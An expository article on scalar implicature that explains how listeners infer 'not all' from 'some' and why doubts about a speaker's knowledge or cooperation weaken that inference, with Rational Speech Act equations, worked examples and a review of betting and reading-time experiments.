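# When listeners stop inferring "not all" from "some": doubts about a speaker's knowledge or cooperation

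## How listeners get "not all" from "some", and what they assume about the speaker

A scalar implicature is a conclusion a listener draws when a speaker uses a weaker word although a stronger one was available. Linguists have studied it mostly through "some" and "all". Suppose Maria is abroad during a storm and phones Paul, the neighbour who has her keys. "Did the windows leak?" she asks. "Some of them leaked," Paul answers. Maria will probably conclude that not all of them did. Paul did not say that, and his sentence would still be true if every window had leaked. She draws this conclusion by assuming that Paul knows the state of the windows and is trying to tell her what she needs to know.

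Either assumption can be wrong. Paul may have looked only downstairs, or he may have reasons to play down the damage. Philosophers and linguists have studied the inference since the 1960s, and many psychologists joined them in the early 2000s. *Remarks on the experimental turn in the study of scalar implicature* (Chemla and Singh, 2014) traces this shift.

John Stuart Mill described both the inference from "some" to "not all" and its dependence on the speaker's knowledge in 1865. In a passage that Geurts quotes in *Quantity Implicatures*, Mill imagines telling someone, "I saw some of your children to-day". The listener may infer that Mill did not see them all, because he would probably have said so if he had. But Mill adds that the listener can presume even this only if Mill must have known whether the children he saw were all of them.

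### Why "not all" looks like an inference

Van Tiel (2014), in *Quantity matters*, collects several reasons to doubt the simpler explanation that "some" just means "some but not all", and they also apply to Maria's windows. Paul can add "in fact, all of them leaked" without contradicting himself, whereas "in fact, none of them leaked" would take back what he said. If Maria had left a note reading "If some of the windows leak, call the glazier", Paul would still call if he found that all of them leaked. And a third person who objected "No, they didn't" would be claiming that none of the windows had leaked, not that all of them had. In each case "some" behaves as though it meant "at least some", with "not all" added from elsewhere.

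Researchers still disagree about where "not all" comes from. Most work on speakers whose knowledge or cooperation is in doubt assumes that listeners infer it by reasoning about the speaker, but a rival school holds that grammar supplies it through an unspoken word much like "only". Sperber, in *The myth of 'scalar implicature'*, rejects the category of scalar implicature and says the supposed cases are a mixed group that are rarely implicatures.

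### Grice's principle and maxims

The word "implicature" comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who lectured on the subject at Harvard in 1967. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the listener works out from what was and wasn't said. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that people who talk to each other usually share some purpose, even if it is only to pass the time. From this he drew the cooperative principle, which says that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at each point.

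Grice placed four groups of maxims under the principle, of which quantity and quality matter most here. The first maxim of quantity is "Make your contribution as informative as is required". The second, about which he had doubts, is not to give more information than that. Under the maxims of quality, speakers should try to say what is true, and in particular should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. The other two groups concern relevance and clarity.

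Grice thought these rules also applied outside language. If someone is helping you mend a car and you need four screws, you expect to receive four, not two or six. He found it harder to explain why people can count on such behaviour. One answer, which he called dull but adequate, is that people learned to behave this way as children and never lost the habit. He also wanted to show that the behaviour is rational, because anyone who wants to give and receive information has an interest in conversations that follow these rules. He was unsure whether he could complete that argument.

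For Grice, an implicature is what the listener must suppose the speaker thinks in order to keep regarding him as cooperative. The listener must be able to work it out by argument, even if in practice people grasp it instantly. Grice's essay does not work through "some" and "all". In 1972 the linguist Laurence Horn added the idea of a scale, a set of words ordered by strength, such as "some" and "all" or "or" and "and". When a speaker picks the weaker word, the listener can use the scale to identify which stronger sentence to compare with the speaker's.

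### The derivation, line by line

With these pieces in place, Maria's reasoning comes out in five lines, much as van Tiel sets them out:

1. Paul said that some of the windows leaked.
2. He could have said that all of them leaked. That would have been more informative, and Maria would have wanted to know it.
3. A cooperative speaker who believed the stronger sentence would have used it. So Paul does not believe that all of the windows leaked.
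4. Paul knows whether all of them leaked.
5. So Paul believes that not all of them leaked.

The sentence Paul passed over in line 2 is the alternative. It is more informative because "all leaked" entails "some leaked" (given that there are windows), but not vice versa. Line 3 is the weak inference, line 4 is the competence assumption, and line 5 is the strong inference. The competence assumption permits the move from line 3 to line 5, which is called the epistemic step.

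With B for "Paul believes that", the weak inference is ¬B(all) and the strong one is B(¬all). The competence assumption is B(all) ∨ B(¬all), meaning that Paul believes one or the other. Line 3 rules out the first option, which leaves only the second, so the epistemic step follows logically once Maria grants the assumption. The inference in line 3 is looser. Allott's *Conversational Implicature* describes the search for an implicature as inference to the best explanation of why the speaker chose those words. Explanations can have competitors, which is why doubts about a speaker's motives weaken the argument at line 3.

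Line 4 is stronger than it needs to be, because the argument works just as well if Paul only has a firm opinion about the windows. Line 5 is a conclusion about Paul's beliefs, so Maria must also assume that he is right to conclude that some of her windows are dry.

Early formal accounts did not separate the weak inference from the strong one. Gerald Gazdar's 1979 account directly derived the strong conclusion, that the speaker is certain the alternative is false. Scott Soames and Horn objected that the maxims alone license only the weaker claim, and Sauerland (2004), in *Scalar Implicatures in Complex Sentences*, formalized the distinction as one between primary and secondary implicatures. His main evidence came from "or". Suppose Paul says, "The kitchen window or the bathroom window leaked." Either half of the sentence alone would have been more informative, so Maria can infer that Paul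 is not certain that the kitchen window leaked, and likewise for the bathroom. But she cannot take the epistemic step for both, because Paul would be contradicting himself if he believed that neither window leaked. Sauerland's theory allows a strong inference only if it is consistent with the sentence and with all the weak inferences. This rules out both steps, so Maria concludes that Paul does not know which window leaked. She can still infer that they did not both leak, since that conflicts with nothing else. The case is good evidence that the weak inference is a real stage, because Maria draws it about each window without drawing the strong one.

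The whole derivation is still called the "standard recipe", the name Geurts (2011) gave it in the chapter *The Standard Recipe for Q-implicatures*. In *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures*, Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous (2025) summarise its three ingredients as a cooperative speaker, a knowledgeable speaker, and a context in which the implicature is relevant.

Geurts came to think that the recipe has the right ingredients but combines them in the wrong order. In his preferred version, Maria asks whether Paul might believe that all the windows leaked, rather than why he avoided a particular sentence. She concludes that he doesn't believe it, because he would have told her. This version extends more easily to cases without a scale. If Paul had answered "The kitchen window leaked", Maria would have concluded that the others did not, even though "the kitchen window"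 is not on any fixed scale of weaker and stronger words. This is an ad hoc implicature, in which the situation supplies the stronger alternative. The choice between the two versions matters little for doubts about the speaker, since both assume that Paul knows whether all the windows leaked and would have said so if they had.

### Taking the assumptions away

Relevance is the easiest ingredient to remove. In an example from Porrini and colleagues, John has a severe peanut allergy and is feeling ill. Someone explains, "John ate some of the cookies", which contain peanuts. Listeners are unlikely to infer that he left any, because whether he did makes no difference to why he is ill. Similarly, if Maria's insurer had asked only whether any water got in, "some of them leaked" would be enough to answer the question, and line 2 of her derivation would fail.

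If Maria has no idea how carefully Paul looked, she cannot make the competence assumption, and her reasoning stops at line 3, with the conclusion that he does not believe that all the windows leaked. If she knows that he never went upstairs, she can also conclude that he does not know whether all of them leaked. This is an ignorance inference, ¬B(all) together with ¬B(¬all). People often confuse it with the weak inference, which leaves open that Paul knows that some windows stayed dry.

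Grice gives an example of this kind in which two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives, hoping to visit. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know that this is less information than the listener needs. Since nothing suggests that the speaker is holding back, the listener concludes that he could not have said more without going beyond his evidence, and so does not know which town the friend lives in.

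Removing cooperativity blocks even the weak inference. Suppose that Paul fitted Maria's windows last year and will have to pay for every one that leaks. He may then have avoided saying "all" because he knows that they all leaked and would rather not admit it. Line 3 no longer follows, so Maria cannot draw the weak inference. Without it, the competence assumption cannot get her to "not all", even if she is quite sure that Paul inspected every room.

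How much Maria can still conclude depends on how far she distrusts Paul. Sauerland observes that some conclusions require more assumptions than others. To accept the sentence itself, the listener only has to assume that the speaker is respecting the maxim of quality. The weak inference also requires the other maxims, and the strong inference requires competence as well. If Maria thinks that Paul would mislead her without lying, she can still believe that at least some of the windows leaked, but if she thinks that he would lie, she has learned nothing about the windows.

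Distrust is only one way for cooperation to fail, and Grice distinguished several. A speaker may quietly break a maxim and so be liable to mislead. He may opt out openly, with a remark such as "my lips are sealed". Or he may break a maxim so blatantly that the listener looks for a hidden message. Grice's best-known example is a letter of reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and his attendance at tutorials. The writer taught the candidate, so he must know more, and he chose to write, so he has not opted out. The reader concludes that the writer thinks the candidate is no good at philosophy and does not want to put it on paper. The letter and the answer about France give too little information in much the same way, but listeners draw very different conclusions from them because they know different things about the two speakers.

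### Three things that suspension can mean

Researchers who report that listeners "suspend" or "cancel" an implicature may mean any of three events. Suppose Maria remembers who fitted the windows, and after the phone call she is not convinced that any of the windows stayed dry.

The listener may not have thought of "not all" and may have taken Paul to mean only that at least some windows leaked. Or she may have understood that Paul wanted her to think some were dry, but not believed it. Or she may have drawn a different conclusion, for instance that Paul has not been upstairs, or that he is hiding something and every window probably leaked.

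A single question will not always distinguish these cases, because a listener's final belief is weak evidence of how she interpreted the words. If Maria is asked whether all the windows leaked, she might say "I can't tell" whether she never inferred "not all" or inferred it and then rejected it. Her answers in these two cases would differ if she were asked what Paul was trying to get across. If she replaced the inference with another, even her answer to the first question should show it, at least if she suspects concealment, because she would then lean towards "yes, all of them". Mazzarella (2015), in *Inferential Pragmatics and Epistemic Vigilance*, warns that experiments on implicature have problems when researchers overlook the difference between understanding a message and assessing whether it is true.

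### Understanding without believing

The theory behind the second possibility, in which Maria understands the message but doesn't believe it, comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010). They propose that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from other people, and call the activity of these mechanisms epistemic vigilance. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to affect the listener, and a false belief sometimes does that better. They argue that communication could not have stayed worthwhile unless listeners could adjust their trust. A reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, that is, willing to share what she knows. These requirements closely resemble the two assumptions behind "not all", but here they bear on whether to believe a message, whereas in Grice's scheme they help determine what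 the message is.

In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to dinner. Andy, who thinks of Joan as an underpaid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy already believes that Joan has some money as opposed to none, so the reply would be pointless if it meant only that. He therefore takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, whether or not he ends up agreeing with her. Sperber and colleagues call this a stance of trust, in which the listener interprets the words as if he were going to accept them, but accepts them only if vigilance turns up no reason for doubt.

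The vigilance account and Grice's make different predictions about Maria. On Grice's account, a listener may work out an implicature only if she has no reason to think that the speaker is ignoring the maxims, so Maria should not infer "not all" once she suspects Paul. On the vigilance account, she still works out that Paul means "not all", and her suspicion determines whether she believes it. Researchers have tried to test these predictions against each other with card games in which the speaker is an opponent.

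The contrast is not sharp. Sperber and colleagues hold that a listener must understand a message in order to accept it, but they think the two processes can run at the same time and that either can cut the other short. Mazzarella goes further and holds that vigilance also helps determine which interpretation the listener chooses. If that is right, strong distrust could sometimes stop a listener from inferring "not all", as one would expect from Grice's account. On Grice's account, a suspicious Maria can still guess what Paul would like her to think, but not by assuming that he is cooperative.

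Researchers also disagree about how much people check what they are told. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read made-up facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal "true" or "false". Participants who were distracted while processing the signal "false" tended to remember the statement as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept what they hear by default and reject it only with extra effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that learning that a Monishna is not a star has no implications for anyone, so the participants had no reason to be careful. They point to a later study by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, which used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. Their reply seems fair, but it suggests that vigilance depends on the stakes, and that a listener with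 little to lose may accept a doubtful "not all".

### Misleading with true statements

Suppose now that all of Maria's windows leaked, that Paul knows it, and that she has forgotten who fitted them. He says, "Some of them leaked." Maria reasons as before and ends up believing that some of the windows didn't leak. This is truthful misleading, which means causing a false belief with true statements, whether through an implicature, a choice of which facts to mention, or an omission. It is possible because, as Grice noted, what a speaker says may be true while what he implicates is false. Most people would hesitate to call Paul a liar. Allott makes the same distinction with a woman who is offered chocolate cake and answers "I'm on a diet" while intending to have some. If she really is on a diet, she has misled her host without lying.

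Listeners can make this kind of inference without a weak word like "some". In *Implicature as a Discourse Phenomenon*, Geurts tells a two-sentence story in which Jill opens a box of five oranges and takes one out. Asked how many are left, people say four. They assume the storyteller would have mentioned it if Jill had put the orange back or someone else had taken another. Listeners rely in this way on whole stretches of talk being complete, so Paul could mislead Maria equally well by carefully describing the kitchen window and not mentioning the rest.

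Checking the facts Paul stated would not help Maria much. If she asks a second neighbour whether some of the windows leaked, the neighbour will say yes. To find the error, she has to wonder why Paul said "some", and a speaker who quietly breaks the maxim of quantity gives her no obvious reason to.

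## A speaker who has opened only some of the letters

Experimenters can control what a speaker knows more easily than what she wants, because she can tell the listener how much she has seen. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, used this to test the competence assumption. In one of their stories, letters to Laura's company almost always have checks inside, and three letters have arrived today. Laura phones to say that she has looked at two of them, and adds, "Some of the letters have checks inside." If she had opened all three, the listener would probably conclude that at least one had no check. But she may have said "some" rather than "all" only because she hasn't seen inside the third letter.

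Goodman and Stuhlmüller modeled this difference quantitatively, then asked people to bet money on how many letters contained checks.

### The equations

The model belongs to the Rational Speech Act (RSA) family, which Frank and Goodman introduced in a 2012 paper. In an RSA model, a listener interprets words by asking which facts would have led a reasonable speaker to choose them. The speaker in Frank and Goodman's model knew all the relevant facts, while the speaker in Goodman and Stuhlmüller's may know only some of them.

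Let s be the true number of letters with checks (0, 1, 2 or 3), and w the words Laura uses, which here are "none", "some" or "all". Her access, a, is the number of letters she has opened, and her observation, o, is the number of checks she found in them. The model starts from a literal listener, an imaginary person who knows what the words mean but never thinks about why someone chose them:

Literal(s | w) = 1/n if w is true in state s, and 0 if w is false in s

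Here n is the number of states in which w is true. "Some" is true if one, two or three letters have checks, so the literal listener gives each of these states a probability of 1/3. "All" is true only in state 3, so the listener gives that state a probability of 1.

Laura uses the literal listener to measure how much her words would tell someone. Her utility, U, is the natural logarithm of the probability that he would give to the true state:

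U(w; s) = ln Literal(s | w)

It is zero if her words would make him certain of the truth, and negative if they would leave him in doubt. If her words are false, it is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

Since Laura may not know the true state, she averages the utility over the states that she considers possible:

Speaker(w | o, a) ∝ exp(α × Σₛ P(s | o, a) × U(w; s))

P(s | o, a) is Laura's belief about the letters after opening some of them, and Σₛ adds up the results for all the states. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The parameter α, often called the rationality parameter, controls how reliably she picks the most useful words. If α is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows, she comes closer to always choosing the most useful ones.

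Laura never says anything that might be false, because a utility of minus infinity in even one possible state makes the average minus infinity too. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, show that the choice rule for a fully informed speaker splits into factors for truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. The economy factor comes from a penalty for longer or harder phrases, which Goodman and Stuhlmüller leave out. For a speaker who is unsure of the facts, Scontras, Tessler and Franke describe the same rule as choosing the words that bring the listener's beliefs closest to her own.

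The real listener knows how many letters Laura opened but not what she found. He therefore averages over her possible observations:

Speaker(w | s, a) = Σₒ Speaker(w | o, a) × P(o | a, s)

P(o | a, s) is the chance of finding o checks by opening a of the three letters at random when s of them have checks. The last step is Bayes' rule, in which P(s) is what the listener believed before the call:

Listener(s | w, a) ∝ Speaker(w | s, a) × P(s)

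*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that it is unclear what use the literal listener would have in Grice's scheme, and that a speaker who plans her words for him is naive rather than pragmatic. This objection is reasonable if the equations are meant to describe steps that people go through. But Grice's argument requires some measure of which sentence would have been more informative, and the literal listener provides one.

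### Three letters, worked by hand

Suppose that all four possible numbers of checks are equally likely beforehand, that α is 1, and that Laura stays silent if she doesn't know any of the three sentences to be true. Silence is an added option, because a speaker who has opened two letters and found no checks doesn't know any of the three to be true.

If Laura has opened all three letters and found one or two checks, "some" is the only true option. If she found three, "some" and "all" are both true. With α at 1, she chooses between them in proportion to the probability of three checks given each word's literal meaning, which is 1/3 for "some" and 1 for "all", so she says "some" a quarter of the time. When the listener hears "some", the weights for one, two and three checks are therefore 1, 1 and 1/4, and the probability of three is 1/4 divided by 9/4, or 1/9.

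If she has opened only two letters, she can't know that "all" is true, so she says "some" whenever she has found at least one check. If just one of the three letters has a check, she finds it two times out of three. If two or three have checks, she always finds at least one. The weights are now 2/3, 1 and 1, and the chance of three checks is 3/8. If she has opened only one letter, the weights are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the chance is 1/2.

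| Letters opened | Laura says "some" if one has a check | if two do | if three do | Chance of three checks after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| Two | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
| One | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (Literal listener) | – | – | – | 1/3 |

Two of these figures are higher than the literal listener's 1/3. Losing the implicature would only return the listener to 1/3, but he also learns from the fact that Laura found a check at all. If she opened a single letter, she is more likely to have found a check in it if most of the letters have checks. This evidence is strongest when she has opened only one letter, because that is when she was most likely to find no check. The literal listener ignores this evidence because he doesn't consider how Laura came to know what she says.

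In the standard recipe, the problem arises before the epistemic step. Once the listener knows that Laura has left a letter unopened, he knows that she doesn't know enough to say "all", so he learns nothing more from her avoiding the word. The weak inference may well be true, but he could have reached it without her words.

Goodman and Stuhlmüller assumed that each letter has the same independent chance of containing a check, rather than treating the four states as equally likely. They chose this chance and α to make the predictions match people's bets as closely as possible, which gave 0.62 for the chance and 3.4 for α. With these values, the probability of three checks after "some" is about 0.01 if Laura opened three letters, 0.28 if she opened two and 0.38 if she opened one. For the literal listener, it is 0.25. The higher α makes Laura much less likely to say "some" when she could say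 "all", so the implicature becomes almost certain. The partial-access figures are lower than before because three checks were less likely than two to begin with (0.24 against 0.44).

They describe the prediction for two opened letters as a very slight implicature, since two checks come out likelier than three. But two was already likelier before Laura spoke, and she would say "some" in either case, so her words don't change the odds between two and three. Scontras and colleagues suggest a better measure, the pragmatic listener's probability minus the literal listener's, with both given the same prior beliefs. By that measure, Laura's "some" counts heavily against three checks if she has opened every letter, and slightly in favour of three if she hasn't.

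### What people bet

For Experiment 1, Goodman and Stuhlmüller recruited 50 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They wrote six stories, about things such as letters, exams and lottery tickets, in which three objects "almost always" had some property. Each participant read three stories, one for each level of access. In the letters story, participants first divided $100 among zero, one, two and three checks to show how many they expected. Then they read what Laura said on the phone and divided the money again. Finally, they bet on whether Laura knew exactly how many letters had checks.

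When Laura had opened all three letters, participants bet much less on three checks than on two (t(43) = −10.2, p < .001). When she had opened one or two, they did not bet significantly more on two than on three (p = .78 and p = .21). Access also affected the bets on three checks (F(2, 102) = 10.18, p < .001), which were lower when she had opened all the letters than when she had opened one or two. This comparison across access levels is more convincing, because participants' prior expectations were presumably much the same at each level. The tests of two against three mix the implicature with those expectations, and the two non-significant tests had about 30 trials each, so they are weak evidence that the implicature had vanished.

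The authors also report a slightly stronger tendency towards "not all" after two opened letters than after one. This is weak evidence, because the degrees of freedom they give (2 and 294) do not fit the comparison they describe, which has two levels of access and two states.

A simpler theory, in which a speaker's ignorance switches the implicature off, could explain most of Experiment 1. In the conference version, *Knowledge and implicature* (2012), Goodman and Stuhlmüller allow that a moderately modular theory, in which grammar produces "not all" and context can only block it, would predict this much. They meant Experiment 2 to go further by using number words. They assumed that "one" literally means "at least one", and that listeners infer "exactly one" by the same reasoning that takes them from "some" to "not all".

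Suppose a speaker has looked at two of the three letters and says that one has a check. If she had found two checks, she would probably have said "two", so she probably found one check and one empty envelope. That makes three checks unlikely, but the unopened letter may still contain a second check, so the implicature should survive in part, ruling out three but not two. With equal prior chances, α = 1, and "one", "two" and "three" as the alternatives, the equations give probabilities of 5/14 for one check, 6/14 for two and 3/14 for three.

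Another 50 participants bet on six combinations of access and number word, and their bets followed this pattern. When a speaker had opened two letters and said "one", participants bet more on one check than on three (t(25) = −3.9, p < .001) but not more on one than on two (p = .92). When the speaker had opened every letter, they interpreted the number words exactly, so "two" meant two and not three. When a speaker had opened one letter and said "one", participants bet no more on one check than on two or three. They bet more on three than on one, as expected if finding a check in one letter makes checks in the others more likely.

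Goodman and Stuhlmüller took Experiment 2 as support for the view that number words literally set only a lower bound, but the result could also arise if "two" can mean either "exactly two" or "at least two". A speaker who has seen two of three letters can safely use only the second meaning, and a listener who realises this will respond as the lower-bound view predicts.

Across both experiments, the model's predictions correlated at .96 with the average bets, and the typical error was about nine points out of 100. Linglib, a library of linguistic theories for the proof assistant Lean, contains a computer-checked proof that the model's equations reproduce all eleven comparisons between states that the library takes from the paper. The proof shows that the model has the qualitative consequences claimed for it, but not that people reason this way.

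### Participants who thought Laura knew anyway

Many participants did not accept that Laura was partly informed. In Experiment 1, they still bet an average of $27 on her knowing exactly how many letters contained checks when she had opened only one, and $35 when she had opened two. In Experiment 2, the average for partly informed speakers was $42. Perhaps some of them imagined that she had another source, or weren't paying attention.

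Goodman and Stuhlmüller dealt with this by dropping every trial in which the participant had bet less than $70 on the intended answer about the speaker's knowledge. The degrees of freedom show that this removed 39 of the 100 partial-access trials in Experiment 1, but only 6 of the 50 full-access trials. In Experiment 2 it removed about half of the partial-access trials. So among participants who heard the speaker say that she had left letters unopened, the main tests cover only those who agreed that she was ignorant.

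The order of the questions adds to the problem, because participants bet on Laura's knowledge after they had interpreted what she said. Someone who took "some" to mean "not all" might then have decided that she must know about the third letter, and the exclusion rule would have removed that person. The rule could therefore have made suspension look more complete than it was.

The paper also analyzes the full data with an extended model, which includes a chance that the speaker knows everything regardless of how many letters she opened. This chance comes from each participant's own bet, and each participant's own prior bets replace the fitted prior. The model's predictions had a correlation of .95 with the average bets, and the median correlation for individual participants was .75. This answers much of the objection, because the doubters now count as evidence for the model. In the worked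 example, a listener who gives a 35 percent chance that Laura knows about all three letters, though she opened only two, should put the chance of three checks at about 0.29 instead of 3/8. He should draw a weak implicature because he thinks she may know about all three.

The fit is less impressive than it looks because, as Skoczeń and Smywiński-Pohl (2021) point out in *Numeral terms and the predictive potential of Bayesian updating*, a close match to data is poor evidence for a model if its parameters were chosen to match those same data. Schwarz raises a more basic worry about α in the blog post *RSA models of scalar implicature*. Fitting α seems to require an independent measure of how much speakers care about being understood, since multiplying the utility by ten has the same effect as multiplying α by ten.

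### Replications

The best evidence that the effect is real comes from *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives* (Zhang, Bergen and colleagues, 2023), which reports four preregistered experiments. Each of the first three had 240 participants, and 448 were recruited for the fourth. The speaker had looked at either two or all three of the objects and said that "some" had a certain property. Participants estimated how likely it was that all of them did. Zhang and colleagues did not exclude anyone for doubting the speaker's ignorance. They told participants to assume that the speaker was describing her knowledge accurately, and checked whether they had noticed how many objects she had looked at.

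They also wanted to know whether the other words a speaker tends to use matter. If Laura often uses number words and has opened two letters, "some" suggests that she did not find two checks, because she would probably have said "two" if she had. In the worked example, adding "one", "two" and "three" to the alternatives lowers the chance of three checks from 3/8 to 3/11 when she has opened two letters, but hardly changes it when she has opened all three. To test for this effect, half of the participants read filler stories in which speakers used numbers, and half read fillers without them. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that participants assigned to "not all".

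| Experiment | Looked at two, no numbers | Looked at two, numbers | Looked at three, no numbers | Looked at three, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 45.1 | 61.9 | 59.9 |
| 2 | 45.4 | 52.3 | 64.7 | 62.0 |
| 3 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 60.8 | 68.0 |
| 4 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 63.1 | 61.3 |

The speaker's knowledge made a difference of 14 to 18 points in every experiment (all p < .001). The effect of number words was less consistent. The predicted interaction was significant in Experiments 2 and 4, fell short of significance in Experiment 1 (p = .094), and was absent in Experiment 3. In Experiment 3, the fillers used only the numbers one to five, and "not all" became more likely whatever the speaker had seen. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these fillers resembled the test stories too closely, which is possible, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

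Even when the speaker was fully informed, participants were only about 60 to 65 percent sure of "not all". The stories said that the objects "almost always" had the property, which helps explain why this figure seems low for a textbook implicature. If each letter has a 0.9 chance of containing a check and α is 1, the equations give a 0.40 chance of three checks after a fully informed speaker says "some", down from 0.73 for a literal listener. So the listener can draw the inference and still think it quite likely that every letter has a check.

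Skoczeń and Smywiński-Pohl repeated the number-word experiment twice in Polish, with 50 participants each time. The first attempt, with people of various ages, only partly matched the original. When the speaker had looked at two objects and said "two", participants bet more on two than on three, as though she had checked everything. But they had already favoured two before she spoke, betting an average of 63 on two and 14 on three, despite the words "almost always". In the second attempt, the participants were students and had to click a button after reading the background before seeing the first question. This time they expected three, and the original pattern returned. Both results fit the claim that people update from whatever they believed before. They also show that such an experiment can easily go wrong if participants don't take in the background.

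The Polish researchers followed the original exclusion rule and lost 85 of 150 partial-access trials in the first experiment and 58 of 150 in the second. They report that the significance tests gave the same results when all the trials were included. They also fitted the model to half of the participants and tested it on the other half. In the second experiment, the error rose only from 5.4 points to 6.1 on the unseen half. In the first, it was 11.6 points on the unseen half, and they concluded that the model did not capture those participants' reasoning. The fitted α was 0.62 in one experiment and 9.47 in the other. A fifteenfold difference between two groups doing nearly the same task supports Schwarz's suspicion that the parameter doesn't measure anything stable about speakers.

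They add that their Polish version of the "some" experiment gave different results. They also note a limitation of all these studies, which is that listeners bet on the letters and not on what Laura meant. Her listeners had no reason to distrust her, so their beliefs should have matched what they took her to mean. The researchers say that separating the two requires a speaker whom the listener does not fully trust. Dieuleveut, Chemla and Spector later tested a speaker who knows the answer but may not be free to share it, and other modellers have built RSA models in which the speaker has her own interests.

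### Other things a speaker may not know

In a 2017 paper on plural predication, Scontras and Goodman applied the same approach to sentences without "some", such as "The boxes are heavy", which can mean that each box is heavy or that they are heavy together. In *Expanding our ontology*, a teaching version of the model, the speaker can make her meaning clear by adding "each" or "together", though the model slightly penalizes these longer sentences. A speaker who has only felt the weight of the whole stack can't say that each box is heavy, so a listener who knows this has a reason to prefer the "together" reading.

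*Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty* (Herbstritt and Franke, 2018) extended the model to expressions of uncertainty, such as "probably", "possibly" and "certainly likely". "The next ball is probably red" suggests that it isn't certain to be red, much as "some" suggests "not all". But the right word also depends on how much the speaker has seen. If she has drawn 8 balls from an urn of 100 and 5 were red, it seems appropriate to say that the next might be red. If she has drawn 80 and 50 were red, she can say that the next will probably be red, although the proportion is the same.

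They also tested an assumption in Goodman and Stuhlmüller's equations, that people form sensible beliefs from a partial look. They showed 104 participants some of the balls from an urn of ten and asked how likely each possible total of red balls was. On the model's assumptions, the best guess is eight red balls whether people see 3 red in a draw of 4 or 6 red in a draw of 8, but the larger draw should make them much surer.

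In the original model, the rule that Laura says only what she knows follows from the logarithm. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of language models, handles it with a separate term in the equation for the speaker. The term is 1 if the norm for the kind of act she is performing allows the words, and 0 if it doesn't. The norm for assertion sets a condition on the speaker's state of mind, while the norm for reading aloud requires only that she say what is printed. If Laura were reading "some of the letters have checks" from a colleague's note, her words would not be evidence of what she had found.

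Goodman and Stuhlmüller's original equations describe a listener who knows how many letters Laura has opened, but on the telephone he often has to guess. Schwarz has modelled a hearer who works out the facts and the speaker's knowledge together, starting with a 0.7 chance that the speaker is fully informed and dividing the rest among three less informed possibilities. In Laura's case, if the listener thinks it equally likely that she has opened two letters or all three, and the other assumptions of the worked example stay the same, the chance of three checks after "some" is 15/59, or about 0.25, between the figures for the two cases. The chance that she has left a letter unopened rises from 0.50 to 0.54, because a speaker who had opened everything would sometimes have been able to say "all".

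## Reading times and eye movements when the speaker lacks information

The bets on Laura's letters show what listeners conclude when they have time to think, but not how they reach that conclusion. Listeners who know that Laura left a letter unopened may never think "not all", or they may think it as soon as they hear "some", as they would with any other speaker, and correct themselves a moment later. In the second case, a busy or tired listener may never make the correction. To find out which happens, psychologists have measured how long people spend on each phrase, where they look, and how their brains respond during a sentence.

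### Reading "some of" and "the rest"

Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, asked people to read short passages at their own pace. In one passage, the narrator either "meticulously compiled" an investment report or "skimmed" it, then said that some of the real estate investments lost money and, in the next sentence, that the rest were successful. A narrator who compiled the report should know whether all the investments lost money, but one who skimmed it might not. The "skimmed" version therefore removes the competence assumption without establishing that the narrator is ignorant.

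Readers spent longer on "some of" when the narrator had compiled the report than when the narrator had only skimmed it, and they then read the later sentence about "the rest" faster. Longer reading times in the first sentence predicted shorter ones in the second.

Neither measure would be enough on its own. A pause at "some of" shows that something took effort, but the cause could be surprise that such a careful narrator would use such a vague word. The lack of a pause wouldn't show that readers drew no inference, either. Politzer-Ahles and Fiorentino (2013), in *The Realization of Scalar Inferences*, found that context affected whether readers inferred "not all", but found no sign that the inference took extra time. "The rest" is a better test of what readers concluded, because it refers to the investments that did not lose money, which readers who have inferred "not all" already have in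 mind. But fast reading at that point doesn't show when they drew the inference. The earlier pause suggests that they at least began to draw it at "some of".

Bergen and Grodner also used passages with "only some of", which explicitly means "not all". The narrator's knowledge made no difference to reading times in these passages, so more careful reading after "meticulously compiled" can't alone explain the effect.

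A third kind of passage continued with "In fact, they all did". Readers who had inferred "not all" from the well-informed narrator should have slowed down here, but they read this sentence no more slowly than readers of the "skimmed" version. Duff, Anand and Rysling (2023) point out in *Incremental computation of scalar implicatures in the Maze task* that readers of the "skimmed" version also had something to revise, since their narrator had seemed poorly informed but turned out to know about every investment. The result therefore doesn't show that taking back an implicature takes no extra effort.

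Duff and colleagues largely failed to reproduce the original pattern. In their third-person passages, Petra either wrote an article about a company's response to a scandal or heard a bit about it, and then realized that some of the marketing executives were fired. With 80 readers, the data were two to five times more probable if Petra's knowledge had no special effect on "some of" than if it had an effect like the one Bergen and Grodner found. For "the rest", the odds against such an effect were between 4 and 20 to 1. People who read the first sentence slowly also read the second slowly. Another 71 people built each sentence by choosing between two possible next words, and Petra's knowledge again made no clear difference.

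The contrast may have been too weak. When 64 other people judged, without time pressure, how likely it was that at least one executive had kept their job, there was only moderate evidence that Petra's knowledge affected their answers. There were also faint signs of the expected pause in the first few passages, before readers had seen many of the same type. Bergen and Grodner's result is therefore good evidence that readers can take a narrator's knowledge into account immediately, but weaker evidence that they do so automatically whenever they meet such a sentence. An automatic check should not depend so much on the materials or wear off with repetition.

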